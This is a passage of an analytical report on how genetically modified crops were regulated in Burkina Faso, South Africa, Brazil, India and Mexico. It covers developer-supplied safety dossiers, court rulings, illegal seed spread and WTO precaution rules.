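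The Indian moratorium and the Philippine order both require proof of safety, but neither defines what would count as proof. Bangladesh is the obvious place to look for long-term health effects, because people there have been eating the fruit since 2014. But the randomized trial followed the farmers who grew it, and without market labels it would be difficult to find out who else has eaten it.

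## Approvals based on the developer's data in Burkina Faso and South Africa

The Philippine assessor who saw no reason to repeat the food tests on Golden Rice was following ordinary practice. The company or institute that wants to release a modified crop usually supplies the safety evidence, and the regulator's scientists review it instead of producing their own. Burkina Faso approved an insect-resistant cotton on this basis and gave it up eight years later because of a defect in the fibre. The country's own researchers had measured the defect before farmers planted the crop. In South Africa, a campaign group spent nine years challenging the approval of a drought-tolerant maize and won, but the judges did not rule on its main complaint, that officials had simply believed the applicant.

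### What a dossier contains and what a small regulator can check

A developer's dossier is the set of test results that a product's maker submits to a regulator. *Pre-Market Environmental Risk Assessment of Transgenic Plants*, a training manual for risk assessors from the Canadian consultancy AGBIOS, reproduces part of Monsanto's dossier on the cotton event MON 15985, which Monsanto sold as Bollgard II. This cotton carries two Bt genes, so a caterpillar that can survive one toxin should still die from the other.

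Monsanto's scientists first identified where the new genes had been inserted in the plant's DNA and whether later generations inherited them intact. They measured how much of the new proteins the leaves and seeds contained. To test whether people could digest the second Bt protein, they put it in artificial stomach fluid, where more than 98 per cent of it broke down within 15 seconds. In artificial intestinal fluid a large fragment survived for at least 24 hours, but the manual argues that the stomach would normally have broken the protein down first. The company used protein made by bacteria in its safety studies, after checking that it matched the protein made by the plant. It grew the cotton at eight American sites in 1998, 90 in 1999 and 87 in 2000, and sent regulators 300 pages of field reports.

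A small regulator could repeat some of these tests. Counting insects in a plot, testing whether seed germinates and feeding leaves to caterpillars for three days all need trained people but little equipment. Local conditions also matter most for these tests, and the manual includes some results from Burkina Faso on how far the cotton's genes spread to neighbouring plants and which insects researchers trapped in the fields. Analysing the inserted DNA or running an animal toxicity study takes a well-equipped laboratory, which Burkina Faso's regulator, the Agence Nationale de Biosécurité, did not have. In the 2008–09 season, when the first Bt cotton seed was planted, the agency's *Determining the genetically modified organisms and specific traits* acknowledged that the agency had no means of its own to detect modified organisms and relied on the national agricultural research institute, INERA.

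Outside scientists usually see less of a dossier than the regulator does, because Article 21 of the Protocol allows developers to keep parts of it confidential. Monsanto gave South African officials one version with the confidential material and one without. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, states in its public summary for the cotton that scientists compared 48 components of the seed, oil and meal and found levels comparable to those of the parent variety. Checking this conclusion would require the individual measurements. Regulators can ask for more information. Philippine assessors who reviewed the same cotton for import as food and feed requested references beyond those the developer had submitted, according to their entry in the Biosafety Clearing-House.

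### Burkina Faso's partnership with Monsanto

Around a fifth of Burkina Faso's workforce is involved in cotton. The country cannot compete with India or the United States on volume, so it sold long, consistent fibre at a premium. In the 1990s insecticide stopped working on bollworms, caterpillars that feed on the flower buds. The Reuters report *How Monsanto's GM cotton sowed trouble in Africa* (Bavier, 2017) uses confidential documents and interviews with more than three dozen people to reconstruct what followed. Monsanto estimated that farmers were spending about 60 million dollars a year on protection and still losing 20 to 65 per cent of the crop.

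In 2001, two INERA scientists called the lack of legislation the main barrier to using modified crops (Traoré and Sanfo, *Limits on The Use of Genetically Modified Cotton In Africa*). INERA still began testing Bollgard II cotton in 2003, before Burkina Faso had any biosafety rules. The Government of Burkina Faso dates its first national biosafety rules to 2004, the biosafety agency to 2005 and the first biosafety law to 2006.

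Meunier (2005) reported in *Coton transgénique ou coton équitable ?* that INERA ran the 2003 and 2004 trials in partnership with Monsanto. INERA's researchers concluded that the cotton controlled caterpillars, raised yields and had no effect on the share of usable fibre in the harvest. But the trials used American varieties, which Burkina Faso did not intend to grow because their fibres were too short. The plan was to move the two genes into Burkinabè cotton while keeping its quality.

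Burkina Faso gave three of its own cotton varieties to Monsanto in 2004, and Monsanto finished work on two. In June 2008 Monsanto delivered 275 tonnes of seed. *Autorisation commerciale du coton Bt* (Noisette, 2008) reports that INERA's director, Gnissa Konaté, said the state owned the new varieties jointly with Monsanto. Bt cotton spread quickly, covering almost three quarters of the country's cotton area by 2014. At the peak, nearly 150,000 households grew it. Delegations from at least 17 African countries came to see it.

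### A defect in the fibre

In the three seasons before Bt cotton was introduced, cotton companies classed more than 90 per cent of the national crop as medium to long fibre. In 2010–11, when Bt cotton made up over half of production, 21 per cent reached that standard. In 2016–17, the first season without it, 98.8 per cent did. *Burkina Faso's Bt cotton Reversal* (Dowd-Uribe 2016) reports a smaller drop, from 80 per cent of fibre in the top class in 2005 to 33 per cent in 2013. Monsanto at first blamed drought and weather. Poor weather could explain one bad season, but not a decline that lasted until farmers stopped growing Bt cotton.

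Most researchers who have looked at the case blame the breeding. Monsanto's breeders crossed an American plant that carried the genes with a Burkinabè variety, then crossed the offspring back to the Burkinabè variety, a step called a backcross. The first cross gives a plant that is half American. Each backcross halves the American share on average, so the Burkinabè share averages 87.5 per cent after two backcrosses and 99.2 per cent after six. Bazoumana Koulibaly, who led INERA's cotton research, said that breeders normally do six or seven and that Monsanto did two. Jane Dever, a cotton breeder at Texas A&M University, told Bavier that three more would have delayed the release by at least a year. They would have brought the Burkinabè share to about 98 per cent.

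Monsanto did not comment on the number of backcrosses. A spokesman had earlier told Reuters, in a story that GMWatch reposted, that all cotton varies in fibre length and that the variation "is independent of the Bollgard II trait". He may well have been right, since the breeders attributed the fault to leftover American genes, not the Bt genes. But Monsanto had done the breeding, so this was a poor defence against the cotton companies' complaint.

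The partners knew about the problem early.

| Period | What the partners knew about the fibre | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | American Bt cotton had fibres too short for Burkina Faso's market | Asked Monsanto to put the genes into local varieties |
| 2006 | INERA's tests found shorter fibres in the new local varieties too | Continued the trials |
| 2008 | INERA's second tests confirmed the defect, with gaps of 0.88 to 2.41 mm across the two years | Started producing seed for farmers |
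| 2009–2011 | Quality fell across the national crop, and Monsanto paid nearly 3 million dollars in compensation | Expanded Bt cotton to more than half of production |
| 2014–2015 | Bt fibres were still up to 2.29 mm shorter | Began phasing the crop out |

In May 2012 Déhou Dakuo, a director at Sofitex, the largest cotton company, said that Monsanto, the companies and INERA had noticed the defect very early, according to Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors modified crops. Wilfried Yaméogo, the head of Sofitex, told Bavier that the companies went ahead because Monsanto promised to fix the fibre before the commercial launch. Reuters could not confirm the promise, and Monsanto did not respond to a request for comment on it.

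### What the biosafety agency looked at

The agency's scientific committee was responsible for examining effects on the environment and on human and animal health, as well as socioeconomic and ethical effects. A lasting loss of export value would have counted as a socioeconomic effect. But when the agency reported on its approval, it called the trials conclusive and did not mention fibre. It described precautions in the fields against cross-pollination and against insects becoming resistant, which are standard biosafety concerns.

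It is hard to blame the agency alone for this, because cotton companies buy and grade fibre every day and had INERA's results. Nobody with an interest in waiting had the power to delay the others. Stricter toxicology would not have helped, because nobody has traced the losses to any harm to health or the environment. Requiring a fibre test of the finished varieties before approval would have caught the problem, whichever body ran the test.

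In 2008 the government also tried to protect itself by seeking a commitment from Monsanto to compensate the cotton companies if problems arose. According to a US diplomatic cable later published by WikiLeaks, Ambassador Jeanine Jackson raised the matter with Prime Minister Tertius Zongo, who had the order changed "to meet Monsanto's terms". The revised version left disputes to legal and regulatory channels and to good faith. Zongo declined to comment. Jackson said she did not recall the details but that supporting American businesses was usually an ambassador's first task.

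If Monsanto had been clearly liable, it might have had a reason to do the extra backcrosses. Instead, its fees depended on the area planted, regardless of how the crop performed. *How power shaped the success story of genetically modified cotton*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers Jessie Luna and Dowd-Uribe, explains that the contract gave Monsanto 28 per cent of the value the cotton was supposed to add. The partners calculated that value by assuming a 30 per cent rise in yield. The actual gain was less than half of the early projections.

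### Who lost money

Cotton companies bought the harvest from farmers as seed cotton, with the seeds still inside, and sold the fibre after ginning machines removed the seeds. Dowd-Uribe puts the fibre share at 42 per cent for conventional cotton and about 40 per cent for Bt cotton. If Bt cotton raised a village's harvest from 100 tonnes to 110, the company would pay farmers for 10 per cent more cotton, but the fibre it got would rise only from 42 tonnes to 44. If shorter fibres also cut the price by 3 per cent, the company's sales revenue would rise by less than 2 per cent. The Burkinabè side estimated that the price fell by between 2 and 5 per cent.

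*Impacts du coton-Bt sur les bilans financiers des sociétés cotonnières* (Fok 2016), a first full assessment of the crop's finances, covering 2008 to 2013, found that farmers as a group gained, although their return on the more expensive seed was "barely acceptable". The companies gained a little while world cotton prices were at a record high and lost money after prices fell. The industry's umbrella body put the companies' losses at about 85 million dollars over five seasons, and Luna and Dowd-Uribe give 76 million. The industry was seeking compensation when it produced its figure, so it had reason to estimate high. In the final settlement Monsanto gave up over 19 million dollars in royalties that the Burkinabè side had withheld, by Yaméogo's account, and the companies dropped their claim.

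Individual farmers faced a good deal of risk that the averages did not show. Seed for a hectare of Bt cotton cost about 60 dollars, compared with 2 dollars for conventional seed, while farmers saved about 40 dollars on insecticide. They therefore spent about 18 dollars more per hectare, which they could recover only with a better harvest. If the first sowing failed for lack of rain, a poor farmer might have to buy the expensive seed again.

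Many farmers still wanted the crop, largely because it saved them the work of spraying, but they had no say when the companies, which supplied all the seed on credit, withdrew it. The national cotton growers' union, the UNPCB, later called for its return, according to Alliance for Science's *Why do academics in the Global North focus on Burkina Faso's problems* (2021). Alliance for Science campaigns for modified crops, but Dowd-Uribe, a critic of how Burkina Faso introduced the cotton, also found that many farmers wanted to keep growing it.

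### What was growing in the fields

The biosafety side of the approval also worked poorly in practice. In December 2015 researchers sampled farmers' plots and tested the plants for the two Bt proteins. *Système semencier et pureté des semences dans un contexte d'utilisation d'OGM* (Bourgou and Fok, 2021) reports that only 29.3 per cent of the supposedly conventional plots were conventional. Of the supposedly Bt plots, 92.6 per cent were Bt cotton, but only 40 per cent had both genes at the level expected from reasonably pure seed.

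This mixing matters because a field in which some plants make only one of the two toxins gives caterpillars a chance to become resistant to the toxins one at a time. It also defeats any plan to keep the crops apart, since most of the supposedly conventional cotton was not conventional. Bourgou and Fok trace part of the mixing to Burkina Faso's seed system, where companies produced far more seed than they needed, farmers swapped it, and ginning factories did not always clean their machines between batches. They also argue that Monsanto's original seed cannot all have contained both genes. That claim is less certain than the field test results, because it rests on the breeding timetable and on their finding no record of how the company selected its plants.

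Yves Carrière, an entomologist at the University of Arizona, went to Burkina Faso in 2009 to set up monitoring. He told Bavier that the universities and state agencies that would normally support such a launch looked weak, and that the release had been rushed. Roger Zangré, the Burkinabè scientist who helped bring Monsanto in, said the country should have built its own capacity first and could not put all the blame on the company.

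### South Africa's drought-tolerant maize

South Africa had much more regulatory experience than Burkina Faso. Its Genetically Modified Organisms Act dates from 1997, and farmers were growing modified cotton within a year or so. An Executive Council decides on permits after an Advisory Committee has reviewed the science. In July 2014 Monsanto applied to release MON 87460, a maize with a bacterial gene. The gene's protein helps cells cope with stress, so the plant loses less yield when water is short.

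This account comes from the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's judgment in *African Centre for Biodiversity NPC v Minister of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries* (2024). Notices in three newspapers in March and April 2014 drew no comments. The Advisory Committee recommended approval in December 2014, and the Executive Council granted the permit on 12 June 2015, eleven months after the application. The African Centre for Biodiversity (ACB), a South African campaign group, appealed in August 2015. A majority of the Appeal Board dismissed the appeal in September 2016, and the minister confirmed the decision by letter that December. The ACB complained that the letter gave no reasons.

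The ACB's experts did not run their own tests. They argued that Monsanto's tests did not answer the right questions:

- Monsanto had found that one fragment of the new protein resists pepsin, a stomach enzyme. Proteins that survive digestion are more likely to cause allergies, so the experts wanted tests on blood serum or animals.
- The plant's pollen contained a lot of the protein, but nobody had studied whether breathing or touching the pollen could cause a reaction.
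- The company's claim that the protein had a history of safe use relied on fermented and digested products, not on maize.
- The toxicity study in mice used protein from bacteria, and the chickens in a feeding study ate raw maize. Neither told the regulator much about South Africans eating cooked maize meal.
- The field trial results were combined summaries that did not give enough detail to interpret.

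These objections vary in strength. Testing protein from bacteria is routine, and the Bollgard II file shows how a company can check that it matches the protein the plant makes. Cooking generally breaks proteins down, so raw maize may well be the stricter test. The points about pollen and the undigested fragment are stronger, because each describes a possible harm and a study that could test for it. The complaint about summaries matters most to reviewers outside the company, who cannot redo an analysis from averages.

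### What the judges decided

The ACB went to the High Court in April 2017 and lost more than six years later. It then won in the Supreme Court of Appeal on 22 October 2024, in a unanimous decision by five judges. Its central complaint was that the Executive Council had accepted Monsanto's claims at face value and that the Appeal Board and minister had rubber-stamped the result. Justice Visvanathan Ponnan set out this argument and said it would be interesting to discuss, but left it undecided. South African courts have therefore not settled how far a regulator may rely on the applicant's data.

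The ACB won on a narrower point. Section 5(1)(a) of the Act requires the Executive Council to decide, for each application, whether the applicant must also submit an assessment of environmental effects and socioeconomic considerations. The record contained no such decision. A dissenting member of the Appeal Board had written that nothing showed Monsanto had been asked for an assessment, and the judges treated this as strong evidence that the Council never considered the question. The approval was therefore unlawful, as were the decisions that upheld it.

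The judges went further on precaution. The High Court had held that the precautionary principle did not apply directly when a court reviews an official decision. Ponnan disagreed because the principle guides how officials use their discretion, and he wrote that it "was triggered and ought to have been applied" in this case. But he said this without weighing the company's answers to the experts, and the order to cancel the approval does not depend on his view of precaution. The law firm Deneys' *Administrative decisions on environmental issues* likewise treats the duty to consider an environmental assessment as separate from the precautionary principle. A future applicant could therefore argue that the remark on precaution does not bind other courts.

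Supporters of the maize reacted angrily. The *Mail & Guardian* opinion article *How judicial overreach blocks progress in South African agriculture* (2024) complained that the judges had ignored safety reviews in several other countries. Those reviews would be relevant if the judges had found the maize unsafe, but the judges made no finding on its safety. Approval in another country also cannot show whether South Africa's Executive Council took a step that South African law requires.

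The minister and the other officials asked the Constitutional Court for permission to appeal. Eleven judges refused on 4 November 2025, according to Nova News' *Constitutional Court upholds landmark GMO ruling in decade-long legal battle*. EnviroNews Nigeria's *ACB expresses relief over South Africa constitutional court victory* reports that they refused because the appeal had no reasonable prospect of success. The 2024 judgment sent Monsanto's application, now Bayer's, back for a fresh decision. The Council could still conclude that no further assessment is necessary and approve the maize again, provided it records that it considered the question. Doing so without answering the ACB's experts would be unwise, given what the judges wrote about precaution.

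The permit had been in place for more than nine years when the judges cancelled it, and the judgment mentions no order suspending it before then. Kenyan courts, by contrast, kept genetically modified food out while they heard the cases against it. A long lawsuit therefore helped the applicant in South Africa and the objectors in Kenya.

### Who pays for the evidence and who chooses the tests

Poor countries have good reasons to let developers produce the data. Trials at 90 sites would exhaust the budget of most biosafety agencies, and the company that made a plant knows its DNA best. Traoré and Sanfo noted that the Protocol also legally requires the exporting side to supply accurate information. A later decree in Burkina Faso, published in the Journal Officiel du Burkina Faso, requires importers and exporters to sign a declaration that their information is accurate. Companies can also disclose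 findings that work against them, as Monsanto did when it identified the undigested fragment in its maize.

A penalty for false data does not stop a developer from submitting accurate data on the wrong question. Monsanto measured fibre length in its American trials of Bollgard II and reported no undesirable traits. That report could be true of American cotton but provide no evidence about the Burkinabè varieties, which did not yet exist. Similarly, an AI developer could test its model honestly in English and then sell it in countries that use other languages, where the results might not apply.

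Money can also affect the local scientists whom a regulator relies on. INERA ran the trials, bred the local varieties, received about 350,000 dollars a year from Monsanto, and did the biosafety agency's detection work. Luna and Dowd-Uribe, drawing on more than 250 interviews, report that Monsanto also funded the studies of how farmers fared, under a contract that gave it ultimate control over the findings. Researchers who raised concerns said they were often silenced or ignored. The studies publicised average gains and gave little attention to how widely results varied. One well-known estimate, that yields rose by 22 per cent and profits by 51 per cent, came from comparing Bt fields with the refuges of ordinary cotton that farmers plant beside them to slow resistance. Farmers may tend a refuge less carefully than a more expensive crop, which would exaggerate the benefit of Bt cotton.

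Broader surveys of the literature suggest that Burkina Faso was not unusual, though they disagree about which ties matter. *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of genetically modified products. Industry funding alone made no detectable difference, but articles with an author employed by industry were much more likely to reach favourable conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016) reviewed 672 articles on how well Bt crops control pests and for how long. About 40 per cent had a conflict of interest, and these reported results favourable to the industry 50 per cent more often than the rest.

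Neither survey proves that industry funding changed anyone's results. Companies may prefer to work with scientists who study products that already perform well, and they may avoid questions likely to produce unfavorable results. Scientists without industry funding can also be badly wrong, as in the French rat study behind Kenya's ban. The choice of questions is the easier problem for a regulator to fix. A small ministry could choose a laboratory to run one or two local studies, charge the exporter for them under Article 15 of the Protocol, and accept the rest of the dossier as it stands.

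## Seeds planted before approval in Brazil and India

A regulator can hold back a modified seed only if farmers cannot get it some other way. Farmers in southern Brazil and western India could, and they were already harvesting the crop by the time officials acted. Brazil legalized the harvests one at a time until Congress rewrote the biosafety law. India approved an official version of the cotton that farmers in Gujarat were growing illegally, but people kept buying the illegal seed. Another unapproved cotton now covers about a quarter of India's cotton land.

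### Smuggled soybeans in Rio Grande do Sul

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean survives the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Schnepf (2003), in *Genetically Engineered Soybeans*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that about 90 per cent of Argentina's soybean crop was Roundup Ready by 2001. Monsanto had no patent there, and Argentine farmers saved and resold the seed. Traders carried some of it into Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state. Osava (2005), in *BRAZIL*, dates the first illegal seed to 1996.

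Brazil's biosafety commission, CTNBio, approved the soybean in September 1998. Greenpeace and the Brazilian Consumer Defense Institute sued at once, and in 1999 a court suspended the approval before anyone had planted the crop legally. The case went to three appeal judges, who had still not decided it by October 2003.

Rio Grande do Sul had its own law against modified seed and announced a crackdown in late 1999. Down To Earth's *Sao Paulo* (1999) reported that industry sources expected smuggled seed to cover a million hectares that year. In 2003 the state's seed producers told the news agency IPS that 70 per cent of the previous year's soybeans had come from smuggled seed, and Schnepf cites an estimate of 80 per cent. The US Department of Agriculture put the illegal share of the whole Brazilian crop at 10 to 20 per cent. GMWatch's *Brazil lifts ban on modified seeds* reported a national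 harvest of about 52 million tonnes. At 2.8 tonnes a hectare, the illegal soybeans would have covered 1.9 to 3.7 million hectares.

Enforcement had been limited to fines and seizures for a handful of growers. Police began sampling crops only in February 2003, about a month before the harvest, according to GMWatch's *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy* (2003). That January, China, the world's largest soybean importer, had rejected Brazil's application to export modified soybeans, partly because Brazil did not officially acknowledge growing any.

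### Legal for one harvest at a time

In March 2003 the government issued a provisional measure, a presidential decree that takes effect immediately but needs Congress's approval. Congresso Nacional's *Lei Nº 10.688* (2003), passed in June, let farmers sell that year's harvest until the end of January 2004, but only as grain or in another form that could not grow. They had to burn anything left over. The old rules would apply again from the 2004 crop.

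In September, just before planting, the government issued a second measure that let farmers sow the seed they had saved, so the old rules did not return. IPS reported that Vice-President José Alencar, who was acting president while Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was abroad, hesitated for three days before signing it and conceded that it contradicted Brazilian law.

Congresso Nacional's *Lei Nº 10.814* (2003) added conditions in December. Growers had to sign a pledge of responsibility or lose access to loans from the national rural credit system. They became liable, without proof of fault, for any damage their crop caused, including through cross-pollination. The law cancelled all penalties for earlier seasons and banned planting seed from the 2004 harvest.

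Congress repealed that last prohibition in the Biosafety Law of March 2005 (translated by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). The law also settled who decides whether a modified crop can be released, which the campaigners' lawsuit had left open. Nobody may release one commercially without a favourable opinion from CTNBio, a panel of 27 experts with doctorates. The crop needs an environmental licence only if CTNBio thinks it could degrade the environment. A council of eleven ministers can take over a case and make the final decision.

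Brazilian law set an end date for the exception twice in 2003, and the government or Congress removed it both times. A grower who believed either date would have paid for certified seed while neighbours planted saved seed without penalty. The state's certified seed companies had hoped to keep 19 per cent of the local market, but after the September measure their association expected to lose all of it.

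### Illegal Bt cotton in Gujarat

In June 2001 Mahyco, the company that later developed India's Bt eggplant, asked the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee for permission to sell Bt cotton. The committee told it to repeat its field trials. Meanwhile Navbharat Seeds, a company in Ahmedabad, was selling Navbharat 151, a hybrid that carried a Bt gene. GMWatch's *Illegal Bt cotton in Gujarat, India* (2001) reports that Navbharat had sold the seed openly since 1998 and that Mahyco's managing director demanded action against the company. Navbharat's head, D.B. Desai, who had once worked for Mahyco, said in India Environment Portal's *Unfair ban* that he had bred the hybrid by conventional methods from plants not known to contain the gene.

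The Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001) gives the official account. The environment ministry bought a packet of the seed, and Delhi University found the gene cry1Ac in it. Two scientists then confirmed the result in fields near Ahmedabad. On 18 October the committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop, destroy the seed and work out compensation for the farmers.

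The order lasted 13 days. Gujarat's officials replied that the cotton covered nearly 11,000 acres (about 4,500 hectares; one newspaper had reported 10,000 hectares) and that farmers had already picked it twice. On 31 October the committee instead told the state to buy the remaining cotton at the support price, remove and destroy the seeds, and store the fibre. It admitted that fibre already on the market had never been tested for safety, and it left the company's liability to the courts. The state's chief minister, Narendra Modi, later India's prime minister, did not want to pursue the growers. In 2004 he recalled telling the ministry "you would first have to arrest me", according to GMWatch's *Gujarat's Chief Minister "BT" crazy* (2004).

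India approved Mahyco's own hybrids in 2002, but the illegal trade continued. In June 2003 the committee was still expressing concern about illegal production in Gujarat. In an essay for CASI, a research centre on India at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Ronald Herring describes a cottage industry that bred new Bt hybrids after the 2001 ban. These sold for less than the approved seed, which cost 1,600 rupees a packet, as BioSpectrum reported. By about 2004 they had reached Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan.

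### Herbicide-tolerant cotton

India's second wave of unapproved planting involves cotton that resists insects and tolerates glyphosate. The committee's minutes mention complaints about illegal sales in December 2009, according to FactChecker's *Top Official Wrong On Claim About Herbicide Tolerant Cotton*. In 2017 the government appointed an inspection panel, which tested 13,361 leaf and seed samples. The panel found the unapproved trait in about 15 per cent of cotton in Andhra Pradesh, Telangana, Maharashtra and Gujarat, and in about 5 per cent in Punjab, Down To Earth reported. In July 2018, weeks after the panel reported, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare (2018) told parliament of "few incidences" in the four states and said it had sent advisories to state governments.

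*Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (Business Standard, 2026) reports the latest estimate, from a study of the 2025–26 season. The researchers estimated that the unapproved cotton covered 6.5 to 7.2 million acres (2.6 to 2.9 million hectares), or 24 to 30 per cent of India's cotton area. They extrapolated the national figure from farmer surveys and plant tests in 16 districts. Two seed industry associations that want the trait approved supported the study, which gives them a reason to prefer a high number. Even the low estimate is too large for a few isolated incidents to explain.

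Jha (2026), in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed*, adds that 98.2 per cent of the samples carried some modified trait, and wrongly treats nearly all of them as illegal, though approved Bt cotton is also modified. Better evidence of illegal seed is that nearly 42 per cent of the samples contained four inserted genes, including Vip3A, an insect-resistance gene that India has never approved.

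### Why officials could not stop the seed

Soybean seed multiplies quickly. Schnepf uses a sowing rate of 75 kilograms a hectare and a yield of 2.8 tonnes a hectare. At those rates, one hectare's harvest can sow 37 hectares the next season and about 1,400 the season after. If growers saved everything, 75 tonnes of smuggled seed, a few truckloads, could cover more than a million hectares by the third season. Border checks therefore have to stop almost all smuggled seed in the first year or two. Anyone can copy an open-weight AI model even faster. Cotton hybrids do not breed true, but their offspring still carry the gene, so a small breeder can cross it into new varieties.

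Both crops saved farmers money or work, and inspectors could not recognise either by eye. In India, manual weeding costs 12,000 to 15,000 rupees an acre, while glyphosate costs 750 to 850. Some farmers were just as keen to have the Bt gene. In May 2001 a group of 25 to 30 from Gujarat travelled 800 miles to have their seed tested for it and were delighted by the results, a scientist recalls in Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India*.

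Officials became less willing to punish anyone as the number of offenders grew. Brazil's agriculture and environment ministers disagreed about the soybeans, but both accepted that strict enforcement would mean burning every modified crop and jailing growers for one to three years. Milder measures did little in the Indian state of Telangana, which set up state and district committees and banned glyphosate on cropland. The 2026 study found 66 per cent adoption of the unapproved cotton there. In 2021 India's government said that no state had reported any production of the unapproved seed (Krishak Jagat, *No state has reported the production of seed of unapproved Bt gene*, 2021). The seed industry now estimates annual sales at 12.5 million packets.

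The nearby state of Paraná did better, although it borders both Argentina and Paraguay, where an estimated 69 per cent of the soybean area was planted with Roundup Ready varieties. According to IPS, Paraná contained the contraband by destroying illegal fields and giving farmers incentives to plant conventional soybeans.

Buyers and lenders can also reach growers whom inspectors miss. China's rejection influenced the Brazilian government more than years of illegal planting had, and the December 2003 law used farm credit to make growers sign. *Legal challenges to proprietary seed regimes in Brazil and India* (Peschard and Randeria, 2018) describes how Monsanto eventually charged Brazilian farmers royalties on the harvested crop instead of the seed. This recovered the company's money, but a check at harvest comes too late to keep a gene out of the fields.

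Sterile seed would have stopped the copying directly, but Brazil's December 2003 law banned it for soybeans, and the 2005 law extended the ban to all crops. Peasant groups already feared that modified soybeans would hand control of farming to multinational companies, and sterile seed would have made farmers buy new seed from those companies every year.

### What the illegal planting cost

The clearest loss was knowledge of who was growing what. Brazil's 2003 rules required labels on shipments with more than 1 per cent modified soybeans, but the grain was already so mixed that a farmers' federation estimated that testing one year's crop would cost about 277 million dollars. In India, Down To Earth's *Silent spread* describes a shop assistant showing a reporter seed packets that advertised protection against both bollworm and glyphosate without mentioning genetic modification. The shop's owner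 then admitted that the seed was technically illegal to sell.

Buyers of unapproved seed have no legal recourse if it fails. *Industry urges farmers to avoid illegal cotton seeds* (Bizz Buzz, 2026) reports a seed industry warning that yields fell from 10–15 quintals to 4–6 in some seasons. The industry competes with sellers of this seed, though, and bad weather or pests could cause the same drop.

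Resistance management also depends on knowing where the crop is. Nobody can require someone who buys unlabelled seed to plant a refuge of ordinary cotton. In Gujarat, according to *Agricultural biotechnology in India* (2005), farmers kept the illegal crop in the field for nine months instead of six to pick more cotton, which probably exposed more generations of insects to the toxin. However, ICAR, India's agricultural research council, reports that the pink bollworm has become resistant to approved Bt cotton too, so the illegal seed cannot be the only cause.

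Evidence of harm to people or wildlife is thin. CTNBio had judged the soybean safe, and Schnepf counts 30 countries that had approved it for import or planting. He reports no illness or environmental damage in Brazil, but he was writing about trade and patents, and nobody was monitoring the people who ate the crop. In India, some people blamed herbicide-tolerant cotton for farmers' deaths from inhalation in the Vidarbha region in 2017. If they were right, the chemicals that farmers sprayed would have caused the deaths, not the plant. Pollen is a more direct concern, because Indian farms are so small that a farmer growing ordinary cotton can hardly keep out genes from a neighbour's crop.

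Some poor farmers gained from the illegal seed. *Stealth seeds* (Herring, 2007) concludes that its spread in both countries served the poor better than the alternatives, because farmers could save, swap and cross it, but that it undermined biosafety rules. The argument is strongest on price and provides little evidence of safety, since cheap seed would have spread just as fast if the gene had been harmful.

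### Delay or weak enforcement

Seed companies blame regulators for the illegal planting. Ajai Rana, who chairs one of the two Indian associations, said that farmers pay extra for illegal seed only because regulators have not approved the trait. The figures for herbicide-tolerant cotton partly support his claim. The illegal seed sells for about 1,200 rupees a packet, roughly a tenth more than the market average, so farmers are not buying it because it is cheaper. Sales of the legal Bollgard II fell 22.3 per cent between 2022 and 2026.

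The regulator did not cause all of that delay. Mahyco withdrew its application for several years because it feared it could not protect the patents or profit under India's price controls, according to BQ Prime's *Despite Knocks And Shocks, Mahyco Reapplies 'In Good Faith'*. In 2023 the committee asked the company for new data on how well the cotton worked and a new socioeconomic analysis. In February 2025 a minister cited the cases before the Supreme Court when asked why approval was taking so long.

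Delay explains much less of the earlier episodes. Smuggled soybeans reached Brazil about two years before CTNBio's approval and three years before the injunction. The lawsuit therefore cannot have started the trade, though it kept legal seed off the market while the illegal crop grew. In Argentina the soybeans were legal, but farmers still built a large black market because the government did not enforce its seed law. In India illegal Bt cotton kept spreading after 2002, when farmers could buy legal seed but the illegal seed was cheaper.

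Paraná is the best evidence that enforcement mattered, because it was under the same injunction as Rio Grande do Sul and had a similar border. This is only one comparison, and IPS notes that the smuggled variety suited temperate climates, so the seed may have been slightly less attractive farther north. Still, a law and a crackdown failed in Rio Grande do Sul, while Paraná succeeded by destroying fields and paying farmers to plant something else. Faster approval would have removed one reason to smuggle, but growers would still have had reason to save and resell seed without paying for it. Long delay can be a failure in itself, as in Kenya, without being the main cause of evasion.

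It may now be too late for India to fix the problem by approving Mahyco's cotton. The application covers the glyphosate trait and the two Bt genes of Bollgard II, but not Vip3A. Two fifths of the study's samples came from plants that would still be illegal if the committee approved the application.

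## Mexico's maize restrictions and the trade rulings on precaution

Smuggled seed defeated the restrictions in Brazil and India. A foreign government can also challenge a restriction under a trade agreement. In December 2024 the United States won such a case against Mexico, which had banned genetically modified maize from tortillas, and Mexico withdrew the ban within weeks. Most parties to the Cartagena Protocol have signed similar trade rules, so the case bears on how well the Protocol's precaution clause protects a restriction when a large exporter objects.

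### What trade law asks of a safety restriction

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994) governs rules that protect human, animal or plant health and may affect trade. A government may decide how much risk it will accept, but it has to justify the restrictions it uses to stay within that limit. Regional trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), contain similar chapters.

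Article 5.1 requires governments to base a restriction on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". The WTO's appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, interpreted this requirement in its 1998 ruling on Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. It held that a government can rely on another country's assessment or follow a minority of qualified scientists, but the assessment must address the risk in question. Europe lost because its studies examined the cancer risk of hormones in general and not the risk from residues in meat.

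Article 5.7 makes an exception where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". A government may then restrict a product provisionally, using whatever information it has, including the measures other countries apply. It must also look for the missing evidence and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time". In a 2003 case about Japanese controls on American apples, the Appellate Body held that the exception applies only when the evidence is too thin for an adequate risk assessment, so uncertainty alone is not enough.

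Article 8 and Annex C, which FAO reprints in full, set separate rules for approval procedures. Regulators must complete them "without undue delay", publish or disclose the normal processing time, tell applicants what is missing from a file, and explain any delay on request.

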